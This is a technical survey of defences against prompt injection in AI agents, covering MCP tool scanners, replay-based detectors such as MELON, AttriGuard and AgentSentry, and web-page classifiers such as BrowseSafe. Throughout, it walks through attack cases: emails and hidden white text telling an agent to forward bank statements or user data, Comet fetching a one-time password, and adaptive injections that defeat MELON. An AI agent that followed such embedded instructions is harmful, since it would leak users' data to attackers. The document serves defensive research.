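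The same paper is about skills that lead a coding agent to recommend software packages chosen by an attacker. This attack is difficult to detect with any sandbox that checks for stolen files or forbidden writes, because the agent may finish its task normally during the test and the harm begins only when a developer installs the recommended package. To catch it, the defender would have to compare the agent's recommendations with and without the skill.

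### Testing tools that return data to the model

Agents also use tools that run as separate programs. Many of these follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent list a server's tools, call one and receive the result.

SkillDetonate mainly looks for secrets leaving the machine. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for outside or sensitive data reaching the model. Suppose a coding agent reads a bug report that tells it to fetch an access key "for debugging". A non-malicious file tool would return the key because it has permission to read the file. Once the key is in the model's context, later instructions could make the agent send it to an attacker.

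The paper's scanner, SandScope, places a different marker in each source of data: files, the tool's inputs, and environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts, often including access keys). It then runs the tool and searches the parts of the result that a model would read. If an environment variable's marker appears there, the tool has exposed that variable to the model.

Tools that support WebAssembly, a portable program format, can run in a sandbox that gives them only the files and settings the defender allows. SandScope also blocks or controls network access by default. Other tools run in their normal form, which keeps their behaviour realistic but doesn't contain them, so the defender needs to add a container or a similar sandbox.

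SandScope finds markers by comparing text, including some simply encoded forms. It can't recognise a marker that the tool has encrypted, compressed or summarised, so Tan and colleagues treat a match as evidence of exposure but don't treat the lack of one as evidence of safety. SkillDetonate's graph can follow encrypted data because it tracks which program read the data and what that program wrote afterwards.

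The first test of SandScope used 30 small programs. It found 16 of the 18 that exposed data or signalled network activity. It missed two programs meant to contact an attacker's server because their output contained nothing for it to match. It raised no false alarms on the 12 harmless programs, but with so few of them, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%.

Real tools were much harder to run. Tan and colleagues selected 100 popular MCP projects and tried to run 91, but only 35 completed the basic test. Of the rest, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start properly, and six failed or timed out during a tool call. The success rate was 67% for dedicated MCP servers and 14% for projects that merely included some MCP code. A marketplace could raise these rates by requiring developers to submit tools in a form that starts automatically, with any test accounts they need.

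In a second pass, SandScope generated more suitable inputs and avoided tools that seemed likely to delete or change things. It ran 33 of the 35 projects and found markers in the results of 12. The markers weren't necessarily signs of security faults. One tool returned a planted environment variable, which could be serious if the variable held a real key. Another only repeated its own input in an error message.

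Tan and colleagues also compared the network access that tools declared with the activity the team observed. Of the 33 projects, 19 declared tools that might use the network, but only five of these showed any network activity. Another four showed network activity that the team didn't expect from their descriptions. One was a desktop configuration tool that tried to contact an outside server for browser support. A defender should investigate such a mismatch, though incomplete documentation could explain it.

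### Checking a tool's code against its effects

Adam and colleagues at Brown University analyse the tool's code, so they don't need to trigger every behaviour. Their system lists every effect the code could have and checks that list against the user's policy before each call. For work on confidential code, it would reject the file-writing tool that also sends usage data, even if the tool never sent anything during a test run.

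The developer puts a small sandbox around the write command, and the user's software sends the sandbox a list of allowed folders with each call. The analyser then checks the code again to make sure that every write goes through the sandbox and that nothing can alter the permissions before they reach it.

Adam and colleagues also tried simpler protections on the six test cases that their full design judged correctly. They recorded sessions with two Claude Haiku models and replayed the same messages under each protection, so differences between model runs couldn't affect the comparison. Anthropic's sandbox with one fixed policy was right in three cases, no better than no protection. Code analysis alone was right in five, blocking all the harmful actions but also a legitimate file change, because it couldn't predict where the tool would write.

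These cases only show that the idea can work. The design requires developers to modify their tools and use the team's sandbox library. It protects mainly against careless developers and misled models. Proving which code a remote server is running takes special hardware support.

The analyser also can't follow a tool's effects into a database, a web service or a command written in another language. The prototype can allow or block whole network domains but can't distinguish between actions on the same website. So a user who wants an agent to read posts on a social network can't use this policy to stop it from publishing posts there.

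## Replaying the agent to see whether untrusted text is steering it

Untrusted text doesn't make system calls itself, so the defender tests it by replaying one of the agent's steps with something changed and comparing the agent's proposed actions in the two runs.

### Rerunning a step on recorded results

An agent's model requests a tool call by writing the tool's name and arguments, and ordinary software executes it. That software can record the user's task, every call and every result. In a replay, the defender edits this record, gives it to the model and reads the next call the model proposes without executing it, so no email is sent, for example. The defender doesn't need a copy of the user's mailbox either, because the record already contains everything the agent has read.

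Suppose a user asks an agent to read today's email and put any appointments in the calendar. A colleague has written that lunch is on Friday at noon, and a stranger has written that the agent must first forward him the user's latest bank statement. After reading both emails, the agent proposes to forward the statement.

To find out whether a proposed tool call came from the user's task or from a stranger's email, the defender can change either one in the record and see whether the agent still proposes the same call. Both tests run after the agent has read the email and before it acts, so the defender can still stop the call.

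### MELON removes the user's task

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, keep the text and take away the task. They reason that an agent working for its user chooses actions that depend on what the user asked for. Once an injection has taken over, the next action depends almost entirely on the text the agent has read. If T is the user's task, A the agent's earlier actions and O the tool results, then:

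- after a successful attack, P(next action | T, A, O) ≈ P(next action | O)
- in a harmless run, P(next action | T, A, O) ≫ P(next action | O)

In the example, an agent that saw only the inbox would have little reason to create a calendar entry, but it would still have a reason to forward the statement, because the stranger's email contains an instruction to do so.

MELON applies this at every step:

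1. The agent proposes its next tool calls as usual.
2. MELON puts all the tool results so far into one block of text and replaces the user's task with a neutral one. In short form, this is "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them."
3. The same model runs on this masked version, and MELON adds any tool calls it proposes to a cache.
4. MELON compares each call from the first step with every call in the cache. If any pair is similar enough, it ends the agent's run.

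MELON raises an alarm when sim(c, h) > θ, where c is a proposed call, h is a cached one, and θ is 0.8. An embedding model turns a description of each call into a list of numbers, and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, and for payments only the recipient and the amount, so differences in a message's wording don't prevent a match.

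MELON needs the cache because the two runs can reach the attack at different times. The real agent may create the lunch entry first and forward the statement later. The masked run has no other work, so it proposes forwarding the statement immediately, and MELON has to store that call until the real agent proposes it too.

The neutral task is meant to make the masked run obedient. Ji and colleagues suggested training a test agent to follow every instruction, and MELON gets a similar effect with a prompt. Because the masked run will often follow injections that the real agent ignores, MELON doesn't raise an alarm whenever the masked run calls a tool. If the real agent ignores the stranger and proposes only the lunch entry, the two runs' tool calls don't match and the task continues.

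### What MELON stops and what it costs

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, which simulates a bank, an office workspace, the messaging service Slack and a travel agency. They used 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, and worded each attack four ways. MELON-Aug is a version that also repeats the user's task after each tool result to keep the agent focused on that task. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, averaged over the four wordings. A run under attack counts as completed only if the agent finishes the user's task and doesn't carry out the attacker's.

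| | Completed without an attack | Completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.41% | 69.08% | 16.06% |
| MELON | 68.04% | 58.78% | 0.24% |
| MELON-Aug | 76.29% | 68.72% | 0.32% |

The averages don't show how much results varied with the wording of the attack. The most effective wording poses as an important message from the user and includes the user's name. It succeeded in 51% of cases against the undefended agent and in about 1% against MELON. But MELON ends the whole run when it detects an attack, so the agent completed only 33% of the user's tasks under that wording. With MELON-Aug, the agent completed 52%, probably because repeating the user's task kept it from following the injection in the first place.

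Comparing only tool calls was the most important part of the design. Comparing the agent's complete responses, including its explanations, raised the attack success rate under the same wording from 0.95% to 17.33%. Removing the cache instead raised it to 1.75%. Varying θ from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference.

Most of the attacks MELON missed aimed to change what the agent wrote, which MELON doesn't compare. The team examined 66 successful attacks across three models, and 48 were of this kind, such as getting the agent to recommend an expensive product. MELON wouldn't catch the CV in the hiring example for the same reason. In another ten cases, the real agent reused information it already had while the masked run called a tool to fetch it again, so the calls didn't match.

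MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, but the extra run can happen in parallel with the original, which limits the delay.

The proof behind the word "provable" in the paper's full title covers a different version of the defence from the one in the table. That version averages the similarity scores from n masked runs, each with a different neutral task. If attacks have an average score μ above the threshold θ, the chance of missing one is at most exp(−2n(μ − θ)²). With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, that is exp(−8), or about 0.03% (the paper gives a slightly lower figure). The bound assumes that errors are independent across runs, which is unlikely when the same model reads the same text every time. Reaching that figure also takes 100 extra runs per step, and the bound doesn't apply if an attacker can push the average score below the threshold.

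### AttriGuard weakens the text

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, keeping the user's task and rewriting the untrusted text so that it still informs the agent but has less power to instruct it. The agent should then still make the calls that the user's task supports, but not those that an injection caused.

They call the quantity they want to measure the control effect of the text on a call c:

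CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and p₀(c) is the probability if the text could only inform the agent. If rewriting the stranger's email reduced the probability of forwarding the statement from 90% to 1%, the control effect would be log 90, or about 4.5. If the probability of adding the lunch entry stayed at 90%, its control effect would be zero. Commercial models don't usually provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the agent once on the rewritten text and checks whether it still proposes the call.

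A smaller language model does the rewriting. At the first level, it turns anything that looks like program data or a ready-made tool call into ordinary sentences. At the second, it also changes commands into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." The third level also removes reasons that make an action seem necessary.

In the inbox example, the rewritten email reports that, according to the text, the bank statement should go to the stranger. The agent still has the user's request for calendar entries, so in the replay it proposes the lunch entry. AttriGuard then asks whether the original proposal survived:

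1. If the replay contains no call to the same tool, the call fails. Forwarding the statement fails here.
2. If the replay contains a call to the same tool with the same arguments, the call survives.
3. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task.

MELON would have ended the run, but AttriGuard blocks the call that failed the test and gives the agent an empty result with a warning to continue with the user's task. When the agent next proposes the lunch entry, that call passes the test and the software executes it.

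The replay keeps the agent's earlier actions unchanged. If it started from the beginning, the two runs could differ for harmless reasons, such as whether the agent looked up a contact before or after opening the calendar, and AttriGuard would block legitimate calls.

AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for checking, so the agent still works from the original. Rewriting can lose details that a tool call needs, such as an exact time or account number. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, giving the agent only the rewritten text and skipping the comparison stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 54% of its tasks under attack, compared with 67% for the full system.

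### How AttriGuard performed

On AgentDojo, He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models against attacks that used four fixed wordings, and no attack succeeded on any model. Without an attack, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 67% of its tasks with AttriGuard and 58% without a defence. With Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 54% and 60%.

With only the first level of rewriting, one type of attack succeeded in 12% of cases. The second level, which the team used for its main results, reduced this to zero.

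Long tasks are more likely to be disrupted because each legitimate call is tested separately and could be wrongly blocked. Some travel tasks need up to 18 calls. If each call had a 99% chance of passing, about one in six 18-call tasks would have at least one call blocked. This may explain why AttriGuard reduced the Llama agent's completion rate on travel tasks by about 20%. The team suggests asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it.

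AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task, from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama. The Llama agent used about twice as many tokens as it did without a defence. The Gemini agent used only slightly more, because the undefended agent used many tokens carrying out attacks. These counts leave out the smaller model that rewrites text and judges calls, so total token use is higher.

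### AgentSentry changes both

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays each step four times, changing the task, the text, both or neither. Instead of MELON's neutral task, it uses a probe in which the model judges whether the text is meant to control the agent. If so, the model has to quote the controlling passage and name the action it calls for. AgentSentry then deletes that passage and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

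In the inbox example, the agent would probably propose the following actions.

| | Original inbox | Inbox without the stranger's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| User's task | Forward the statement | Create the lunch entry |
| Probe | Forward the statement | No action |

AgentSentry calculates two main scores from these replays. The first, from the top row, is the share of replays with the original text that contain the agent's proposed call, minus the share that contain it after the deletion. The second is the same difference in the bottom row, for the action that the probe found. AgentSentry runs each replay once, so both scores here are 1 − 0 = 1, and it raises an alarm because both are above zero.

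The top row shows that the agent's call depends on the deleted passage. The bottom row confirms that the passage contains a request for an action. If the agent had ignored the stranger and proposed the lunch entry, the first score would be 0, because the agent would still propose that entry with the passage deleted.

After an alarm, AgentSentry continues from the cleaned text. In one recorded test, the user asked for a lunch appointment, and the description of a calendar event contained an instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it to an outsider and delete the sent message. The probe found this instruction immediately, but the agent's first two proposals were to look up a contact and create the appointment. The agent still proposed both actions when the instruction was deleted, so AgentSentry allowed them. The third proposal was to read the unread email. The agent no longer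 proposed this when the instruction was deleted, so AgentSentry blocked the call, and the agent finished without accessing the email.

About 40% of the tasks that the agent completes under attack are ones it finishes by continuing after an alarm. In 560 attacked office tasks, the full system and a version that stopped at each alarm both prevented every attack, but the full system completed 92% of the user's tasks and the other completed 55%.

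AgentSentry also looks for gradual changes. It fits one straight line to the last three probe scores and another to the last three values of a score that measures how much the agent's proposals depend on the user's task. It can raise an alarm if the first line rises or the second falls steeply enough. With the team's settings, probe scores of 0, 0 and 1 are sufficient, so AgentSentry sometimes cleans text that the agent was ignoring. This does less harm than it would in MELON, because AgentSentry lets the task continue.

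A third rule covers delayed attacks. If the probe found a harmful action in one of the last few steps and the agent now proposes exactly that action, AgentSentry treats it as an attack.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on a newer version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases and three models. No attack succeeded against any model, so the 95% confidence interval for each model's attack success rate is 0 to 0.39%. AgentSentry intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks, and agents under attack completed 76% of the user's tasks.

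AgentSentry did less well on long tasks where the attacker's instruction had to persist in the agent's memory or arrived in pieces from several sources. Of 96 such attacks, 11 succeeded, and AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 matching harmless tasks.

AgentSentry can often reuse a result instead of running all four replays. For example, if the probe finds nothing to delete, the two columns of the table are the same. With the model Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry increased the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds and used 1.8 times as many model calls and 2.5 times as many tokens.

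*Agent-Sentry* (2026) has almost the same name but works differently. It records where every value in a proposed call came from and uses this record to allow the call, block it or mark it as ambiguous. It checks ambiguous calls against a list of permitted values from trusted sources, and a language model compares any that are still ambiguous with the user's request. For example, forwarding an email and then deleting it is possible but unusual, and may mean an attacker is removing traces.

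### Rival teams get worse results

In their own papers, the three systems all have attack success rates close to zero. Other teams' tests show larger differences between them. Each row of the table averages several kinds of attack.

| Defence | Tested by | Agent's model | Attack success rate | Completed under attack | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.24% | 58.8% | 9.3% |
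| MELON | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.95% | 30.3% | 23.7% |
| MELON | Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.27% | 46.3% | – |
| MELON | He and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 10.46% | 45.5% | – |
| AttriGuard | He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 52.3% | – |
| AttriGuard | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.15% | 72.3% | 25.8% |
| AgentSentry | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0% | 74.1% | 2.1% |

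Some of the differences arise because the teams used different attacks and versions of AgentDojo, and because He and colleagues left out 62 attack cases that AttriGuard isn't designed to stop. Each team also knew how to set up its own defence and had more reason to improve it than its rivals'. AgentSentry's results are the least certain because it is the newest of the three and the table has no outside test of it.

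AttriGuard lets the agent continue after a blocked call, so its 25.8% is less serious than it looks. GPT-4o still completed 73% of its harmless tasks with AttriGuard, compared with 78% without a defence.

All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may obey fewer injections, in which case a replay would have less to catch but would still slow down every task.

### When the user tells the agent to follow an email

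Suppose the user says, "Do what Sam asks in his email," and Sam has written, "Please send the March report to the accountant." The agent proposes to send the report, as it should.

MELON would raise a false alarm when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in the untrusted text. Its neutral task also tells the model to follow any instructions, so the masked run proposes the same call. Zhu and colleagues report that all nine of MELON's false alarms with GPT-4o were in tasks of this kind, although their appendix counts only eight. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill said which account to pay. They argue that these alarms are correct because following unchecked instructions is risky. That's a reasonable warning to give a user, but if the payment is stopped, the agent still hasn't done what the user asked.

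AttriGuard would probably allow the call. The rewritten email reports that the March report should go to the accountant, and the user has asked the agent to do what the email asks. But if an attacker had taken over Sam's account and asked for the report to go to a stranger, AttriGuard would allow that call for the same reason. This is why He and colleagues exclude cases where the user lets untrusted text decide the whole action. They still expect AttriGuard to help when the text decides only part of the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page's language can legitimately determine whether the email goes to Alice or Bob, but the page would have to steer the agent for an email to go to Carol.

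AgentSentry's probe has instructions not to treat ordinary procedures as attempts at control, so it might allow Sam's request. If the probe quoted the request, AgentSentry would delete a sentence the agent needed. The team lists this as one of the system's practical limits.

More replays wouldn't solve the problem, because the user wanted the text to determine the action, and it does so in both the honest and the hostile case. The defender needs other information, such as whether Sam really sent the email. Without it, the agent can show the user the exact recipient and attachment and ask for confirmation.

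### Known-answer detection and DataSentinel

A defender can also run a model on suspicious text without replaying the agent. Known-answer detection gives the model a small extra task whose answer the defender already knows. If the model fails to give that answer, something in the text has probably interfered with the task.

*DataSentinel* (2025) builds on this idea. It generates a random key, for example one with seven characters, and puts the instruction "Repeat [secret key] once while ignoring the following text:" before the content. If the key is missing from the detection model's output, DataSentinel classifies the content as contaminated. In the inbox example, it would detect the injection if the model started writing a message to the stranger instead of repeating the key.

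This is a behavioural test, because the verdict depends on what the model did rather than on its opinion of the text. However, the detection model isn't the user's agent and doesn't have the user's task, so an injection could fail to distract it and still steer the agent. An attacker might also evade the test with an instruction that lets the model repeat the key first.

Zhu and colleagues object that known-answer detection finds an attack only after the agent has carried it out. That's true if the defender adds the known-answer question to the agent's own prompt, but a separate detection model can check the text before the agent reads it.

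DataSentinel did poorly in the tests by He and colleagues. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced the average attack success rate only from 16.9% to 14.0%. Attacks that tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions rarely worked even without a defence. Attacks that pose as messages from the user were more effective, succeeding about a third of the time without DataSentinel and more than a quarter of the time with it.

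### Canary and other classifiers

GitHub Next's *Canary* only uses its models to classify text, although its name suggests that a small model reads the text first to see whether the text harms it. Three models without tools read the same content and vote "harmful" or "harmless" according to a written policy. Two matching votes decide the result, and Canary blocks the content if the votes are invalid or inconclusive.

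GitHub Next tested this on 590 inputs, made up of 400 changes to software packages and 190 conversations with or without prompt injections. Half of the inputs were harmful. The best group of three inexpensive models missed 4 of the 295 harmful inputs and blocked none of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8, an expensive model, missed 3 on its own. These results are much better than those of most skill scanners in MalSkillBench, but the inputs were a fixed set that nobody had rewritten to get past Canary.

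Canary doesn't check whether the text changes what an agent does, so it can block an injection that the agent would have ignored. Its advantage is that it runs before a more capable agent sees the text. Its models can still be misled, but they can do little damage directly because they have no tools and only two permitted answers.

Another kind of classifier, a probe on the numbers that a model calculates internally as it reads, needs even less compute. It adds almost no work because the agent's model makes these calculations anyway. This kind of probe is unrelated to AgentSentry's, which is a prompt. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026), Anthropic runs such classifiers on tool results in many of its products.

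Kale and Vishwanath tested classifiers of this kind on six models and found that the usual training method taught the classifiers to recognise the wrong features. In the training data, injections tended to appear at certain points in a conversation and made the tool results longer, so the classifiers learned to recognise position and length. At the default threshold, they flagged a median of 80% of conversations that contained no injection but were at the same point in the same task as one that did. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

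Adding both kinds of harmless example to the training data reduced these rates to 17% and 11%. Those rates are still too high for automatic blocking, but the classifier is meant only to choose which results need a slower check. A replay could be that check, although it would not be run on attacks that the classifier missed.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In October 2025, Nasr et al. reported that many defences that work well against fixed attacks can fail when attackers adapt their wording to the defence. He et al. then used a version of the same attack method to test AttriGuard and several other defences.

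The method keeps a varied collection of injections and has a language model rewrite the most promising ones. It tries each new version on the defended agent and uses the result to guide the next attempt. In tests by He and colleagues, the attacker also had a description of the defence, the user's exact task and a list of the calls that the defence had blocked. A real attacker would rarely know all of this, but could practise on their own copy of a public agent.

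The test covered 61 randomly chosen attack cases, first with up to 200 attempts on each and then with up to 500. The table shows the share of cases in which the attack eventually succeeded against an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash. PIGuard is a trained classifier, and PromptArmor asks a language model to remove injected instructions.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Up to 200 attempts | Up to 500 attempts |
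|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 5% | 52% | 57% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 7% | 7% |

MELON went from stopping every fixed attack to being the weakest of the four. It assumes that a successful injection works without the user's task, so an attacker can defeat it with an injection that depends on that task. For example, the stranger's email could say that calendar entries are valid only once he has a copy of the bank statement. An agent with the calendar task might then forward the statement, while the masked run, which has no calendar entries to make, might only summarise the email. The paper doesn't report whether the successful attacks worked this way.

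AttriGuard did much better, but the 7% comes from only four successful attacks out of 61, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 16%. With Llama 3.3 70B, six of the 61 attacks succeeded. AttriGuard also used its strictest level of rewriting for this test, which blocks slightly more legitimate work than the level used for its main results.

Some of the injections tried to manipulate AttriGuard itself, for instance by claiming that nobody was allowed to modify the request, but none of these attempts worked. Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The visit may be harmless in itself, but it lets the attacker show the agent another page. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there, and the agent treated the visit as a useful part of its task, so the text contained no command for AttriGuard to weaken. The success rate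 therefore depends heavily on how many of the attacker's goals could pass for part of the user's task.

Zhang and colleagues also tested AgentSentry against 36 attacks they had prepared, each aimed at a particular part of it, such as the probe or the deletion step. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and two of those also worked against AgentSentry. This result isn't comparable with AttriGuard's 7%, which counts cases in which an attacker could learn from hundreds of attempts. AgentSentry also intervened in 6 of 36 harmless tasks in this test, a higher rate than in the main test.

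Both successful attacks gave the agent a false fact. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to the accountant, and a poisoned contact list gives the attacker's address as the accountant's. The list contains no instruction, so AgentSentry has nothing to delete. In MELON's masked run, the agent would have no reason to send anything, and AttriGuard's rewriting would preserve the address because the agent needs it. The agent would be following its user's request, and a replay can't show that the address is wrong.

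## Testing web pages for agents that browse

A web page contains both code and text, so a defender testing one for an agent needs a sandbox for the scripts and a trial reader for the text. The defender also has to find out what text the agent will receive, because it can differ from what a person sees on the screen.

### Loading the page in a disposable browser

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare printers, and the agent is about to open a shop's product page. The page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to email the user's details to the shop.

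The defender first opens the page in a disposable browser. This browser runs in a virtual machine or container with no saved passwords or personal files, and the defender deletes it afterwards. The browser runs the page's scripts while a monitor records network requests, downloads and new processes, which shows whether the page attacks the browser itself. Running the scripts also loads text that may be missing at first. Many shops initially send an almost empty page and use scripts to fetch the text, so a scanner that reads only the first response could miss the white sentence.

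The defender then saves the finished page in two forms. One is a screenshot, which records what a person would see. The other is whatever the agent's own reader extracts, such as the page's source code (HTML), a simplified text version (Markdown), or the accessibility tree, an outline that browsers produce for screen readers. The white sentence is invisible in the screenshot but appears in the extracted text. Text that appears only in the agent's version is worth checking, though much of it is harmless, such as image descriptions for blind users.

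Finally, the defender gives the extracted text and the user's task to a model with imitation tools. Its email tool records a message but sends nothing. If the model tries to email the shop, the defender can replay the step without the white sentence to check whether that sentence was the cause. The trial model should receive the page in the same form as the real agent does, because an agent that works only from screenshots would never see the white sentence.

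*Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how the security team at Brave, a browser company, hid instructions in a web page using white text and HTML comments. When a user asked Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, to summarise the page, it followed the instructions and fetched a one-time password from the user's email.

Khodayari and colleagues used a similar browser test to check which injections people could see. They opened each page in an automated copy of Chrome, waited 30 seconds for its scripts, and examined the element that contained the injection. The text had too little contrast with its background in 2,397 cases, and other elements covered it in 1,860, with some injections in both groups. About 55% of the pages carried injections in HTTP headers, which are metadata that a server sends with a page. An agent that receives only the page's text doesn't get these headers, so testing everything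 the server sends would cause needless alarms.

### Client honeypots and JSAND

Security researchers automated visits to suspicious websites long before agents browsed the web. A client honeypot is a decoy computer that visits websites to see whether they attack it, rather than waiting for attackers as an ordinary honeypot does. It typically opens each page in a real browser inside a virtual machine. If a new program appears on the machine without anyone agreeing to install it, the page has probably exploited a flaw in the browser. Researchers call this a drive-by download.

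A real browser reveals only attacks that work on it. If a page targets an old plug-in that the browser doesn't have, nothing happens. An emulated browser can report that it has the plug-in and record how the page tries to use it.

In *Detection and Analysis of Drive-by-Download Attacks and Malicious JavaScript Code* (2010), Cova, Kruegel and Vigna present JSAND, a tool that runs a page's JavaScript in an emulated browser and checks for anomalies using measured features of normal JavaScript. Wepawet, a public website where people could submit pages for analysis, used JSAND.

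The features reflect how the attacks work. *Detection of Drive-by Download Attacks Using Machine Learning Approach* summarises four steps of an attack from the 2010 paper. The attacker redirects the browser through a chain of addresses, hides the script under layers of encoding, prepares the browser's memory for the malicious code, and exploits a fault in a plug-in. An emulator can count the redirections, measure how much code the script generates as it runs, record how much memory it fills, and log what it sends to each plug-in.

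Dynamic analysis often took tens of seconds per page, according to Canali, Cova and colleagues (2011). Their paper, *Prophiler*, proposed a fast filter to reduce the number of pages that needed dynamic analysis.

Rieck, Krueger and Dewald (2010) built CUJO to check web pages quickly enough to protect people as they browse. It runs in a proxy between the browser and the web and blocks malicious scripts before they reach the browser. It detected 94% of drive-by downloads with few false alarms and took a median of half a second per page.

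These systems look for attacks on the browser, so they would pass the printer page, because its white sentence doesn't need a plug-in or fill memory.

### BrowseSafe reads the page instead of running a trial

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), from Purdue University and Perplexity, describes a classifier that checks text before an agent reads it. The researchers mark every tool that can return outside content, and any result from a marked tool triggers a check. The classifier examines the raw page, not another model's summary, because an injection could have influenced the summary.

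BrowseSafe divides long pages into pieces and checks them in parallel. If it flags any piece, it blocks the whole page and gives the agent a notice instead. The notice leaves out the details of the attack so that the agent can't follow the injected instructions while explaining them to the user. The check runs while the agent plans its next step, which reduces the delay it adds.

The BrowseSafe team built a benchmark of 14,719 pages by adding generated prompt injections to pages modelled on content that a real browser agent had read. They put harmless comments, hidden fields and similar features in both malicious and harmless pages, so that a classifier couldn't tell them apart by those features alone. On 3,680 test pages, half of them malicious, BrowseSafe detected 84% of the malicious pages, and 98% of the pages it flagged were malicious. It took under a second per page, compared with about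 2 seconds for GPT-5 and 23 to 36 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Hidden text was easier to classify than visible text. Across more than 20 models, the team found an average balanced accuracy of 91% for injections in HTML comments but only about 75% for those in rewritten visible paragraphs. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless pages that pass. Comparing a screenshot with the extracted text therefore mostly finds attacks that classifiers already catch fairly well. This comparison can't detect a malicious sentence in an ordinary customer review, because the sentence appears in both the screenshot and the extracted text.

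### Real injections and a smaller classifier

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark to 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair differ only in whether they contain an injection. Perplexity's browser agent had encountered 32,187 of the injections on real websites, and the team rewrote the surrounding pages to remove personal information.

The team trained a small text classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, on some of the pairs and compared it with general models on the rest. The table gives results for two of the forms in which an agent can receive a page. The detection rates are calculated from the published scores.

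| Detector | HTML: detected | HTML: false positives | Markdown: detected | Markdown: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 94% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 97% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 77% | 3.8% |

A second classifier, which reads only screenshots, detected 93% of attacks with 6.1% false positives. Checking several forms of a page can also help. The open model GPT-OSS 20B detected 74% of attacks using the single form that worked best for it, and 88% when an alarm on any of three text forms counted as a detection.

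The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because, unlike the general models, it had trained on similar pages. Every model's detection rate is also probably too high. The team found the real injections with an existing classifier and a list of suspicious phrases, then kept only those that received at least four of six votes from three language models, so injections that fool most detectors are likely to be missing.

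Even a low false-positive rate causes trouble over a long task. If a classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless pages, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless pages is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, assuming the errors are independent. With BrowseSafe-Guard, this chance is about 33% for 30 HTML pages and about 90% for 30 Markdown pages. The agent can often use another source, but not if the blocked page belongs to the only shop that sells the printer.

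### Recognising an injection and resisting it

Chen and colleagues also tested how 15 models respond to the attacked pages. They gave the models a legitimate task and simulated tools for opening pages, sending email, submitting forms and saving notes. Another model judged whether each response moved towards the attacker's goal.

The models followed injections in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74%), the same model flagged the page when asked separately to classify it. In the other 26%, a classifier based on the agent's own model would have missed the injection. A trial run could catch many of these cases, provided the model responds the same way twice. The prompt told the models to finish every step without asking for confirmation, which probably made them more likely to follow instructions than a cautious agent would be.

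A trial run has to examine everything the model tries to do, because a successful attack may not disrupt the user's task. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues attacked an agent protected by BrowseSafe-Guard. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something in the sandbox, such as a file or message, the agent also completed the user's task. An agent reading the printer page could send the email and still produce an accurate price comparison.

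The same experiment let an attacker revise each injection up to 64 times, using feedback from the agent, a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. After eight attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 79% of tasks without the BrowseSafe-Guard classifier and 60% with it. By the end, the figures were 94% and 84%, so the classifier slows a persistent attacker more than it stops one. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed from 98% to 91%.

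### WebMCP-Phalanx and its agent without tools

Some pages may soon offer tools to agents directly. Under WebMCP, a draft web standard, a shop could give an agent a tool that adds a printer to the basket. Any script on the page can register such a tool, including an advertising script that an attacker has taken over.

*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) combines monitoring in the browser with a separate model that reads doubtful content. The browser component labels each tool green, yellow or red. While a tool runs, the browser compares its behaviour with its declaration. If a tool declared as read-only contacts a server, its label changes to red. The check runs on the live page, so the data may already have been sent by the time the label changes.

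The separate model, called the quarantine agent, reads doubtful tool descriptions and checks results before either reaches the main agent. Like Canary's models, the quarantine agent has no tools, so an injection that misleads it still can't make it send an email. The next table shows how many of 80 attacks of each kind succeeded.

| Defence | Attack in a tool's description | Attack in a tool's result |
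|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Labels only | 71 | 38 |
| Labels, and rules that remove text | 25 | 2 |
| Labels and quarantine agent | 0 | 2 |

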